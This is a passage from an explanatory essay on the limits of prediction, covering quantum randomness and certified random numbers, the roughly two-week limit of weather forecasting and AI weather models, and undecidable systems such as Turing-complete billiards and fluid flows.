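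Antony Valentini has argued for a version of the theory in which matter settled into the quantum probabilities over time. A forecaster might beat the quantum odds using matter that never settled, but no one has found any.

Superdeterminism rejects the assumption that the settings are unrelated to the hidden variables. If the state of the photons is correlated with the settings Alice and Bob choose, the photons can follow local instructions and still give $S$ above 2. Hossenfelder and Palmer (2019), in *Rethinking Superdeterminism*, defend this as a route to a deeper theory. Experimenters have tried to make such a correlation implausible by using light from distant quasars to choose the settings, so that any common cause would have to lie in the remote past. This does not exclude a correlation that has always existed. Many physicists reject superdeterminism because it seems to need a conspiracy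 or extremely fine-tuned initial conditions, objections that *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (2023) tries to answer.

If superdeterminism were true, quantum results might be predictable in principle, but the information needed might be very hard to collect. Hossenfelder and Palmer give the example of a newborn baby. Examining the baby would reveal its blood type, but whether the child will one day climb Mount Everest depends on information that is spread over much of the world on the day of the birth. The hidden variables could be spread out in the same way. There is also no working superdeterministic theory from which to calculate a forecast.

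In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own world, and the state of the whole universe develops without randomness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised 2026). A perfect predictor could calculate that state for all time, but it could not tell Alice which result she will see, because afterwards one Alice will see $+1$ and another will see $-1$.

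The encyclopedia entry illustrates this with an experimenter who takes a sleeping pill. Assistants then move the sleeper to room A or room B, depending on a quantum result. The experimenter who wakes in each room can sensibly wonder, before opening their eyes, which room it is. Before the experiment, there was no fact about which room they would wake in. How to justify the usual probabilities on this view is still controversial, but the forecaster would give the experimenter the same advice as in ordinary quantum theory.

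### A public source of randomness

Because a Bell test can rule out prior instructions, it can also show that the numbers it produces could not have been predicted. Stefano Pironio and colleagues first did this with ions in two separate traps, but the traps were so close together that a signal at the speed of light could have passed between them during the test. *Experimentally Generated Random Numbers Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signaling* (2017) describes a test with photons that ruled out such a signal.

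Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024), in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, turned the method into a public service in Boulder, Colorado. Their two stations are about 110 metres apart, and hardware random number generators choose the settings while the photons are on their way. Each run makes 15 million trials in about a minute. The raw results are heavily biased, and gathering the 820 bits of certified unpredictability that the process needs takes about 11 seconds on average, at roughly one bit per 3,300 trials. A program called an extractor then combines the raw results with independent random bits from another public service and condenses them into 512 nearly uniform bits. In the first 40 days the process succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, with an error of at most about $2^{-64}$ each time. Most failures came from software errors in the timing equipment.

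The certificate depends on the physical assumptions that nothing can signal faster than light, the settings are independent of the photon equipment, the distances and times are accurate, and the recording devices work as specified and are secure. None of these assumptions is about how difficult a calculation is, so a hypercomputer could predict the photons' results no better than anyone else. If it could do better, its forecast would be the kind of extra information that Colbeck and Renner rule out.

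Prediction would also allow signalling if a hidden program produced the results. Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable*, suppose that a deterministic program produces the results of a Bell test. To exceed the limit of 2, the program must make at least one person's results depend on the other's settings, say Bob's results on Alice's settings. If Bob knows a bound on the program's running time, he can test candidate programs against past results until one keeps fitting. He can then work out from his own result which setting Alice chose, so she can send him messages faster than light. If such messages are impossible, no program of this sort produces the results.

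This argument alone would not exclude an uncomputable rule, which only a hypercomputer could follow. *Impossibility of memory in hidden-signaling models for quantum correlations* (2020) extends the argument to such rules and finds that the hidden signals would still become usable unless something in nature prevented anyone from keeping records of the past.

A hypercomputer could attack other parts of the Boulder service. It could forge the chains of cryptographic checksums that protect the records against later tampering, because their security relies on calculations that are too hard for ordinary computers. It also matters that the settings come from physical devices. If a program chose them, a hypercomputer that controlled the photon source could work them out in advance and send photons with instructions that faked a high value of $S$.

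### Randomness that depends on a slow opponent

A customer who buys random numbers over the internet cannot easily check that the seller kept the two stations of a Bell test apart. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (*Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, 2025) used a method that needs no Bell test and no trust in the seller. The customer's computer generates random quantum circuits, which are lists of operations for a quantum processor, and sends them to the seller. The seller must quickly return one string of 56 bits for each circuit. Each circuit makes some strings more likely than others. A quantum processor produces the likely strings by running the circuit, whereas an ordinary computer has to simulate it.

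Liu and colleagues ran the test on a processor with 56 qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits), each stored in a trapped ion. It returned 30,010 valid strings, averaging 2.15 seconds each. Simulating one circuit would have taken about 100 seconds on Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer. To check the strings, they simulated 1,522 of the circuits on four supercomputers, at a combined speed of up to $1.1\times10^{18}$ operations a second. The strings scored 0.32, above the pass mark of 0.3, on a scale where unrelated strings score about 0 and perfect ones about 1.

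A dishonest seller could run some circuits on a quantum processor and simulate the rest, and would know the simulated strings in advance. Liu and colleagues calculated that a seller with four times Frontier's power would still have needed a quantum processor for at least 1,297 strings to pass. They therefore certified 71,313 random bits, about 4% of the bits they received. At the same level of confidence, the share would be 12% against a seller with one Frontier and practically nothing against a seller with six. The calculation covers only sellers who cheat in this way and assumes that no one has a much faster simulation method.

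A seller with a hypercomputer could therefore choose every string in advance and still pass the test. So could a seller with a fast enough ordinary computer, since simulating a quantum circuit is a finite calculation. Harder circuits would not help, because the customer has to simulate some of them to check the answers.

If the seller did use a quantum processor, though, the hypercomputer could calculate the exact probability of each of the $7\times10^{16}$ possible strings, but could not predict which one the processor would return.

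## The weather two weeks ahead

Errors in a weather forecast grow faster the smaller they are. To make a forecast, a computer divides the atmosphere into boxes, estimates the present wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each, and uses the laws of fluid motion to calculate the values a few minutes later. It repeats this calculation until it reaches the day being forecast.

Meteorologists often score a forecast by mapping the height at which air pressure falls to about half its sea-level value, then comparing the forecast's departures from the seasonal average with the real ones. A perfect match scores 1, an unrelated map scores about 0, and a forecast counts as useful above 0.6. By this measure, the best forecasts are useful for about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier, according to *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues,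 2019). Hurricane forecasts have improved even faster. The average error in predicting an Atlantic storm's position five days ahead was smaller in 2016 than the two-day error in 1990.

Most meteorologists expect this progress to stop at around two weeks, however good the computers and instruments become. Recent experiments with AI weather models have led some researchers to question that limit.

### Why each improvement adds less time

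The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued for a limit to weather prediction in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969). He considered a fluid with eddies of many sizes, such as the atmosphere, where gusts swirl inside clouds and clouds sit inside storms a thousand kilometres wide. Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that an error in the position of a large low-pressure system doubles about every three days. An error in one of its clouds doubles faster, and an error in a small eddy inside the cloud doubles faster still.

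An error in the forecast of a small eddy soon grows as large as it can, at which point the forecast eddy resembles the real one no more than a random eddy would. Meteorologists call this saturation. By then the error has affected slightly larger motions, where errors also start to grow. In this way, errors spread from gusts to clouds to storms.

Palmer gives a simple sum to show why this leads to a limit. Suppose that the observations are perfect, and that the only flaw in a forecast is that it treats the air inside each 10 km box as uniform. Suppose also that such forecasts are good for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes removes the errors at the old box size but leaves those at half that size. If the smaller errors grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half of seven days. The next halving adds half as much again, and the total is

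$$7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + \dots = 14 \text{ days}.$$

If each halving adds $q$ times as much time as the one before, the total is $7/(1-q)$ days. The factor $q$ depends on how fast eddies of different sizes turn. In ordinary three-dimensional turbulence, wind speed is proportional to the cube root of an eddy's size, so the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to its size to the power 2/3. Halving the size therefore multiplies the time by $2^{-2/3}$, about 0.63, and the total becomes 19 days instead of 14. If eddies of every size took the same time to turn over, $q$ would be 1, each halving would add another seven days, and the total would have no limit.

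That last case is ordinary chaos, as in the fish pond. The growth rate $\lambda$ is the same for errors of every size, so a forecaster can reach any date by making the starting error small enough. In Lorenz's fluid, $\lambda$ rises as the error shrinks, and a forecaster cannot get past a fixed date without removing the error entirely. Lorenz concluded that such a fluid would be "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems", even though its laws allow no chance. With the values he chose for the atmosphere, a forecaster could predict individual clouds about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

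A forecast with no starting error could in principle run forever, but any error, however small, restores the limit. When Palmer wrote, mathematicians had not settled whether the equations of fluid motion behave this way. Forecasters don't need the answer, because their starting error is never zero.

Whether weather forecasts have a finite limit depends on which kind of turbulence the atmosphere resembles. Because the atmosphere is a thin layer on a spinning planet, its largest motions are nearly two-dimensional. *A New Theoretical Framework for Understanding Multiscale Atmospheric Predictability* (Sun and Zhang, 2020) describes how the wind's energy falls at smaller scales. For weather systems it falls at about the rate that makes $q$ equal to 1. Below a few hundred kilometres it falls more slowly, and $q$ is about 0.63. *On the predictability of flows with many scales* (Snyder, 2004) reviews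 calculations with simplified turbulence models, which suggest a finite limit for three-dimensional turbulence but not for two-dimensional turbulence. The atmosphere contains both kinds, so its smaller motions should impose a finite limit.

Lorenz's own model did not separate them. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to the model is that he combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with the energy pattern of three-dimensional turbulence. Jule Charney and colleagues had reached the figure of two weeks before him, in 1966, using an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz's lasting contribution is his explanation of why better measurement should eventually stop helping, which researchers can now test with modern weather models.

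### A start ten times better

In the usual test, researchers run a weather model twice from slightly different starting states and treat one run as the real weather and the other as the forecast. Lorenz (1982) described this practice as already common. Because both runs use the same laws, the test leaves out model error and measures only how fast the starting difference grows.

Zhang and colleagues did this with the model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was using for its daily forecasts, which had boxes about 9 km wide. They ran ten 20-day forecasts from each of six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set of runs, the starting states differed by as much as the real uncertainty in the observations. In the other, the differences were a tenth as large, an accuracy they thought observers would probably never achieve.

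The tenfold improvement extended useful forecasts of mid-latitude weather by up to five days, from about ten days to about fifteen. It extended forecasts of small-scale weather, such as thunderstorms, by much less.

One example is a cold spell that reached northern Europe in January 2016. The standard forecast, made 15 days earlier, missed it. A second forecast had a starting state that differed from the first forecast's by a tenth of today's uncertainty. It predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold in most of the United States, but temperatures in the United States were near normal. After 15 days, each of ten forecasts with slightly different starting states looked much like a random choice from the usual weather for the time of year.

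If errors grew as in ordinary chaos, a second tenfold improvement would add five more days and a third would take the forecast to 25. By Lorenz's argument, each improvement would add less than the one before. Zhang and colleagues tested only one tenfold step, so their experiment does not show how quickly the gains shrink. It also covered only six starting dates in two seasons, and Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh criticised its methods. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) defends the estimate that a tenfold improvement adds at most five days. Similar experiments have found slightly longer limits, with errors levelling off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

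Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that for two winter storms, most of the initial uncertainty was in the largest weather patterns. They suggest that errors in those patterns may often spoil a regional forecast before errors from small eddies have had time to spread to larger scales. Today's forecasters can therefore still improve their forecasts by measuring the large patterns better, even if Lorenz is right about the final limit.

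### Noise from molecules

Better instruments could reduce errors in measuring larger eddies, but no weather instrument could record the random motion of air molecules. This motion, called thermal noise, pushes the smallest eddies so weakly that engineers normally leave it out of calculations of turbulence. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this noise could still ruin a forecast.

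Computers cannot fully simulate the air near the ground, because it is hundreds of thousands of times more turbulent, on the standard scale, than any flow they can simulate with thermal noise included. Bandak and colleagues instead used a shell model, which represents the motion at each size by a single number. Each size is half the one before, and each number affects only the numbers for nearby sizes. The team ran the model many times from exactly the same starting state, changing only the thermal noise.

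The runs first diverged in their smallest eddies. Once eddies of one size had become fully random, the disorder spread to the next larger size, and so on up to the largest. At the size examined most closely, the differences between runs were 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the noise could have produced there directly, so almost all of the disorder came from smaller eddies.

For eddies bigger than about 10 cm, the time until the motion became random followed a simple rule:

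$$t = 3.4\,\varepsilon^{-1/3}\,\ell^{2/3}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the size of the eddy in metres, $t$ is in seconds, and $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which turbulence turns energy of motion into heat. In the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.04 watts per kilogram of air, so $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$ is about 2.9. For a 1 km eddy, $\ell^{2/3}$ is 100. Multiplying these by 3.4 gives about 990 seconds, so a 1 km eddy becomes random in about 17 minutes. A 10 cm eddy becomes random in about two seconds.

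The formula does not include the strength of the noise. In ordinary chaos, weaker noise would take longer to matter, but in this model the larger eddies would become random at nearly the same time even in a gas with a thousandth of the noise.

Heninger's estimate for a pinball suggests that a superintelligence could not escape the limit for long by tracking every molecule. A molecule of air travels about 70 nanometres between collisions, a few hundred times its own width, so each collision multiplies an error in its position several hundredfold. Even if the forecaster knew every position to within a Planck length, the error would reach the size of a molecule after about ten collisions, which take little more than a billionth of a second in air at ground level.

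The rule of 17 minutes does not apply directly to storms and jet streams. Putting 1,000 km into the formula gives a little over a day, but forecasters routinely predict weather systems of that size a week or more ahead. The formula describes three-dimensional turbulence, and $\varepsilon = 0.04$ describes air near the ground. Motions hundreds of kilometres across are nearly two-dimensional, and errors in them grow at a rate that depends little on size. In a thesis, Tsz Yan Leung found that motions in this larger range strongly slow the rapid growth of errors from smaller scales. Leung suggests that the rapid growth may become visible only in global models that can represent motions a few kilometres wide.

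Bandak and colleagues stress that they used a simplified model, and no one has confirmed the result for a real fluid. But it does not seem to be limited to shell models. Tuteri and Freitas (2026), in *Designing turbulence through hierarchies*, simulated a chain of pendulums in which each rod has half the length and half the mass of the one above. The chain obeys ordinary mechanics, so it could be built. Thermal noise in its smallest links reached the largest within a fraction of the time the largest took to swing round.

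Individual motions in the shell model were unpredictable, but different kinds of noise produced the same probability distribution of outcomes. A forecaster who knew that distribution could therefore give reliable odds for a large eddy, even though measuring the noise better would not help.

### A month of weather with hindsight

The most direct challenge to the two-week limit comes from GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast is a neural network that learned from records for 1979 to 2015 to predict the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, without solving the equations of fluid motion. Feeding each prediction back in produces a longer forecast. The training records came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining old observations with a physics-based model.

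Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, looked for the starting states from which GraphCast would have predicted the weather of 2020 most accurately. They began with the ERA5 record for a given day, ran a two-day forecast and compared it with what had happened. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how a small change in each starting value would alter the forecast's error. They adjusted the values to reduce the error and repeated the process up to 100 times. They then extended the forecast three days at a time, repeating the adjustments at each length, until it covered two weeks.

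They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of the year. The error ten days ahead fell by 86% on average, with a range of 77% to 91%, so the method worked in every season and every weather pattern they tried. For 61 of the dates, they used more decimal places and fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather. These forecasts stayed useful, by the standard of 0.6, for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

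This is a hindcast, a calculation about the past that uses knowledge of what came next. Vonich and Hakim chose each starting state by looking at the weather it was supposed to predict, which a forecaster cannot do in advance. They claim only that such starting states exist, not that anyone could find them in time.

The existence of a good starting state is weaker evidence of predictability than it may appear, because such a state can exist even when the outcomes are random. Suppose a coin is tossed 30 times, and each head is recorded as "more than half full" and each tail as "less than half full". In the pond example, where next week's level is $4r(1-r)$, one can always work backwards from the last toss to find a starting level, specified to about ten decimal places, from which the pond follows the whole list. That starting level does not help predict toss 31.

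Weather has more structure than a series of coin tosses, and adjusting the starting state could not make GraphCast reproduce just any sequence of maps. Vonich and Hakim note that the starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the weather it has to match. This gives some protection against a meaningless fit, but less than it seems, because in a chaotic system the later digits of a single number can hold a lot of information. Vonich and Hakim found that single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, was not enough for fits much longer than 14 days.

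When Vonich and Hakim fitted only 14 days of weather, the errors started to grow at the normal rate on day 15 and caught up with those of the unadjusted forecasts near day 30. The forecast for day 20 was good because the fit had already placed the model close to the true weather of day 14, so it was in effect a six-day forecast. In the longer experiment, all 27.5 days of useful skill fell within the 32 days used for fitting.

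They also tried the adjusted states in a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. If the adjustments had only corrected mistakes in the ERA5 record, a second model should have benefited nearly as much. Four days ahead, the error fell by 62% in GraphCast's forecasts but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather's, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. Much of the gain must have come from starting states that cancelled GraphCast's own errors. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, since Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting moments and works on a finer grid. But the adjusted states in this test were fitted to only 14 days of weather, so the test gives no evidence of skill at 30 days in a second model.

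Some of the adjustments look like real corrections. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other researchers had already found that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. Repeating the process for 12 dates with a reconstruction of past weather that GraphCast had not trained on gave similar gains. But applying the average adjustment to every date reduced the error by only 1–2%. The rest of each adjustment was specific to its date, and most of the resemblance between adjustments disappeared once their dates were more than a day or two apart.

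Observations would have to be far more accurate to supply those adjustments. GraphCast is chaotic, and Vonich and Hakim found that small errors in it double about once a day. If useful skill extended from 10 days to 27.5, errors would have time to double 17.5 more times, so the starting errors that matter would have to be nearly 200,000 times smaller. That figure applies to GraphCast, where errors of every size grow at the same modest rate. If Lorenz was right about the real atmosphere, no reduction would be enough.

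### The missing butterfly

Vonich and Hakim draw the opposite conclusion about Lorenz, arguing that if errors in small eddies really destroyed all forecasts after two weeks, no starting state could have followed the real atmosphere for a month. They find it more natural to think that small errors only weakly affect the large patterns. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) had argued from equations for two-dimensional flow that interactions among many eddies can even make large patterns more predictable.

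But GraphCast may be poorly suited to settling this question. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether AI models show Lorenz's effect. According to Palmer, they divided the usual uncertainty in the starting state by 1,000 so that the small-scale errors had room to grow. In a conventional physics-based model the errors grew extremely fast at first, as Lorenz predicted, but in Pangu-Weather they did not. In a 2026 follow-up, Selz and Craig found the same lack of rapid early growth in several AI models of quite different design, and suspected that the training data were responsible.

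Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested that suspicion with a small mathematical model of the atmosphere that Lorenz designed in the 1990s. Its eight slow variables represent large weather patterns, and its 256 fast ones represent small-scale motions. The team trained 12 neural networks of identical design, varying only the data. Some networks received only the slow variables at long intervals, much as real AI weather models receive only large patterns every few hours. Others received all the variables at every time step.

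Tiny errors grew explosively in the networks given complete data, as they do in the true system. In the networks given coarse data, errors did not grow explosively but about eight times more slowly than in the true system, because these networks had learned the average effect of the fast motions on the slow ones without simulating the fast motions. They were also about seven times more accurate than the networks given complete data at predicting the slow variables.

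Hassanzadeh and colleagues separately ran the four versions of Pangu-Weather, which move forward in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With shorter steps, tiny errors grew faster and more like those in a physics-based model, while the period of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Part of that fall may reflect the number of steps, since the one-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day and can add an error each time. The artificial atmosphere is better evidence, because the networks trained without its fast variables lacked the explosive growth even with the shortest steps.

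They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. Physics-based models cannot do this for long, because reversing friction and mixing is like unstirring milk from coffee, and small errors grow rapidly. The AI models still gave useful reconstructions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with useful forecasts up to 9.1 days ahead. Networks trained on complete data from the artificial atmosphere failed at running backwards, as accurate models should. AI weather models have apparently learned a smoother system than the real one, in which small errors grow more slowly.

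*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. In all four, the errors moved from smaller to larger scales, as they should, but the models had difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth of the smallest errors. The test used forecasts from a single date in June 2021.

Vonich and Hakim used a version of GraphCast with grid boxes about 110 km wide at the equator, which are too coarse to represent small eddies. Their experiment therefore cannot show how much those eddies harm forecasts of the real atmosphere. The model's forecasts did follow the real weather, which suggests that its large-scale behaviour is close enough to the atmosphere's for this to happen from a well-chosen starting state. The coin-toss example shows that a model can do this even when the real path was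 unpredictable.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the one-hour version of Pangu-Weather shows the true butterfly effect. They point out that physics-based models have flaws too, so an AI model is not wrong just because it disagrees with one. No one can run the real atmosphere twice from nearly the same state to measure the two-week limit directly, so it remains a well-supported estimate. A limit of 17 or 20 days would not be surprising, but the GraphCast experiment does not show that a forecaster without hindsight could reach 30.

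### More computing or more instruments

AI models have already shown that better calculation can improve forecasts without better observations. They outperform the leading physics-based models on many measures for up to ten days ahead and, according to Chen and colleagues, run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Few experts had expected AI models to do this well. Lorenz thought that forecasting from past records alone would require an enormous amount of data. A later estimate put the requirement at $10^{30}$ years of records, but GraphCast and similar models needed about 40 years.

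That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what happened next. Neural networks learn general rules for how weather patterns change, and can apply what they learn in one region to another. A superintelligence might find even better methods, so any limit set for it should be based on the atmosphere rather than on current methods.

Hypercomputers could remove every error of calculation. They could solve the equations of fluid motion on as fine a grid as anyone liked, and they could compare every possible starting state with all the observations ever made to find the most likely ones. This comparison might improve forecasts a good deal, since the adjustments to the Hadley circulation suggest that existing data could correct errors in today's starting states. A large enough ordinary computer could come as close as the observations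 justified, so none of this needs a halting oracle.

Neither machine could calculate what the observations leave out. Weather observations are typically tens of kilometres apart. Palmer explains that they determine the large patterns well, but that errors in motions a kilometre wide are already almost as large as they can be when the forecast begins. On a finer grid, the computer would have to guess the missing eddies. Countless arrangements of eddies would fit the same readings and lead to different storms two weeks later.

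Denser observations would help only slightly, even with billions more sensors. Placing one sensor in every cubic kilometre of the lowest 10 km of the atmosphere would take about five billion of them, and halving the spacing would take 40 billion. By Bandak and colleagues' formula, an error takes about ten minutes to grow from the scale of molecules to eddies of 500 m and another six to reach 1 km. The extra 35 billion sensors would therefore delay the errors by about six minutes, and a perfect record of every smaller eddy would add only ten more. In calmer air higher up, where $\varepsilon$ might be a thousand times smaller, these times would be ten times longer, but the total delay would still be under three hours.

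The larger gains, including Zhang and colleagues' five days, would come from reducing errors in motions tens to thousands of kilometres wide. That depends as much on satellites, balloons and aircraft as on intelligence, although a superintelligence could design better instruments and decide where to put them.

Beyond the limit for daily weather, forecasters can still predict averages. ECMWF has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997 and monthly ones since 2004, and finds that they have definite skill beyond two weeks for suitably chosen quantities. Forecasters also run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and count how often each kind of weather occurs. Aid agencies use these counts to send food and medicine before a disaster, once its probability passes a level they agreed on in advance.

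More computing would improve such odds, especially for rare events, by allowing more forecasts. A storm with one chance in a thousand has about a 5% chance of appearing in at least one of 50 forecasts, but would appear in about ten of 10,000. AI models are fast enough to make sets of that size practical. It is less certain that their odds can be trusted, because the forecasts would agree too much if errors grew too slowly in the models. AI models have also done worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, which have few or no examples in the training data.

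## Billiard tables and fluids that behave like computers

Weather forecasters fail at long range because they cannot measure the air finely enough. In some systems, a forecaster could know the law and the starting state exactly and still have no general method for answering certain questions about the future. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, described such a system, whose only moving part is a particle bouncing between curved mirrors.

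Ordinary chaos does not cause this problem. Moore explains that the state of a typical chaotic system can be written as an endless string of digits that shifts one place at every step. Someone who knew the whole string could find the state 1,000 steps ahead by starting to read 1,000 digits further along. Predicting further ahead requires knowing more digits, but the calculation stays easy.

Moore's system also changes a few digits of the string as it moves, according to a fixed rule. This is enough for it to behave like a Turing machine, with the string as the tape. The halting problem then becomes the question of whether the particle will ever enter a particular region. No algorithm can answer this for every starting position. The same is true of most questions about the particle's long-term behaviour, including whether it is chaotic. In one of Moore's examples, nearby starting points even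 move apart more slowly than in ordinary chaos.

### A ball that follows a program

Moore's particle moved in three dimensions, but *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) shows that one ball on a flat table with fixed walls can also simulate any Turing machine.

A simple Turing machine shows how their tables work. Its tape has a 1 in cells 0 and 1 and a 0 everywhere else, and its head starts at cell 0. If the head reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves one cell to the right. If it reads a 0, the machine stops.

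Miranda and Ramos encode the tape as a base-3 fraction, writing 0 for each 0 and 2 for each 1. The first digit stands for cell 0, the second for the cell to its left, the third for cell 1, and so on, alternating sides. This tape, whose only 1s are in cells 0 and 1, gives $x = 2/3 + 2/27 = 20/27$. They then shrink the fraction to fit a stretch of the launching wall that depends on the head's position. When the head is at cell 0, that stretch is the middle third, so the ball starts $1/3 + x/3 = 47/81$ of the way along the wall.

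The ball leaves at right angles to the launching wall and hits a second wall that reads the tape. It arrives between 3/9 and 4/9 of the way along if cell 0 holds a 0, and between 5/9 and 6/9 if it holds a 1. The reading wall slopes in opposite directions above these two stretches, so the ball enters a different corridor in each case. Angled walls erase the 1 by shifting the ball 2/9 to the left, to 29/81. Two parabolic arcs then move the head to the right by turning each position $y$ into $y/3 + 2/3$.

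| Steps completed | Cells 0, 1 and 2 | Head at cell | Ball's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 47/81 ≈ 0.580 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 191/243 ≈ 0.786 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 25/27 ≈ 0.926 |

The head now finds a 0, and the ball takes the corridor to an exit wall.

Miranda and Ramos also build a table for a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. Because a ball's path can run backwards, the machine must be reversible, but Charles Bennett had shown that a reversible machine can do any computation. The program determines where the ball starts. If the program halts, the ball reaches the exit, hits the wall there at right angles, retraces its path and then travels back and forth forever. If the program never halts, the ball never reaches the exit and its path never repeats. No algorithm can therefore determine for every launch point whether the ball will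 reach the exit, or whether its path will repeat.

Miranda and Ramos describe their table explicitly, and the ball's motion has to carry out every step of the program. This rules out a trivial construction in which someone who already knew which programs halt builds a table that sends each ball to the matching side. Predicting the ball on that table would also be as hard as the halting problem, but only because the answers were built into the shape of the walls.

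### What a halting oracle would need to know

A forecaster with a halting oracle could find out whether a ball launched from exactly 47/81, or any other launch point that encodes a tape, would ever reach the exit. An ordinary computer can find out whether the ball gets there within a million steps by following it using exact fractions. Even with the oracle, the forecaster could not determine, for every table and launch point, whether the ball returns to a given region infinitely often.

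The oracle's answer would apply only to an exact launch point. In the example, moving the ball to the right by 2/729 of the wall's length (about 0.3%) puts a 1 in cell 2, and the machine runs for an extra step. A smaller shift can change a more distant cell, which a universal machine might not read for a very long time. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) points out that Moore's design also needs infinitely precise positioning.

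The walls would have to be equally precise. To read cell $k$ on the right-hand side of the tape, the wall needs $2^{2k}$ straight pieces for each symbol, each covering $3^{-(3k+2)}$ of the wall's length. On a wall a metre long, cell 10 would need two million pieces, each about a third of the width of a proton. The pieces for cell 24 would be shorter than the Planck length.

### A duck in a current

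Fluids can also carry out computations. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) used the equations for a fluid without friction. They started with a rule that moves each point of a disc to another place on it, so that applying the rule repeatedly runs a universal Turing machine. They then constructed a steady current that carries every point of the disc round a loop and back to the disc, at the place given by the rule. Miranda illustrates the result with a rubber duck drifting in the current: no algorithm can determine, for every starting point, whether the duck will ever enter a chosen region.

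Cardona and colleagues also had to exclude starting states that already contain the answer. Even the system that only shifts a string of digits would "solve" the halting problem if the string listed what the program would do at every step. They therefore allow only starting states that someone can work out from the program itself.

This fluid flows on a three-dimensional sphere, not in ordinary space, and the team designed the sphere's geometry, including its distances, to suit the current. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) describes a flow in ordinary space, but that flow extends without limit, and its ability to compute is known to survive only disturbances that fade quickly with distance. *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021) describes currents that change over time, in a space that may have as many as $10^{35}$ dimensions. The equations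 for fluids therefore allow undecidable behaviour, but there is no evidence that the sea or the atmosphere behaves this way.

### A wave that no computer can follow

A computer can calculate the billiard ball's position at any given time, but it can't always do the same for a wave. *The wave equation with computable initial data* (Richards and Pour-El, 1981) describes a wave that a computer can calculate to any accuracy at the start but not one unit of time later.

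A spherical sound wave shows how this can happen. Let $f(r)$ be the extra pressure at a distance $r$ from the centre at the start, when the air is at rest, and let sound travel one unit of distance per unit of time. At time 1 the extra pressure at the centre is

$$f(1) + f'(1),$$

where $f'(1)$ is the slope of the starting wave at distance 1. Now list all computer programs in order. If program $n$ halts after $s$ steps, add the ripple $2^{-n-s}\sin\big(2^s(r-1)\big)$ to the starting wave. Each ripple is very low but has a slope of $2^{-n}$ at distance 1.

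A computer can calculate $f(r)$ to within a small margin by running each program for a limited number of steps, because programs that halt later add ripples too low to matter. But the slope at distance 1 is the sum of $2^{-n}$ over every program $n$ that ever halts. If program 1 is still running, the computer cannot rule out that it will halt later and add a half to the slope. A halting oracle could determine which of the first 50 programs halt, which would give the pressure at the centre to within $2^{-50}$.

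In *non-computable waves*, an email to other logicians, Weihrauch (2000) asked whether someone could use this result to build a "wave computer" that outperforms a Turing machine. One objection is that the starting wave is physically unrealistic. In the example, if the unit of distance is a metre, any program that halts after 119 steps or more needs ripples shorter than the Planck length. Air is made of molecules and cannot carry such ripples. Bauer (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, uses the wave to argue that computable laws do not guarantee computable results, but agrees that the example is problematic.

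According to a theorem in *Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics*, a computable start guarantees a computable result for laws of this general kind only if a small change in the start always has a proportionately small effect. The wave equation fails this test when the size of a change is measured only by the wave's height, because a very low ripple can still be steep. If a computer can also calculate the starting slopes, it can calculate the later wave. A forecaster who has measured only the pressure has the more ordinary problem of missing data.

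### Noise removes the undecidability

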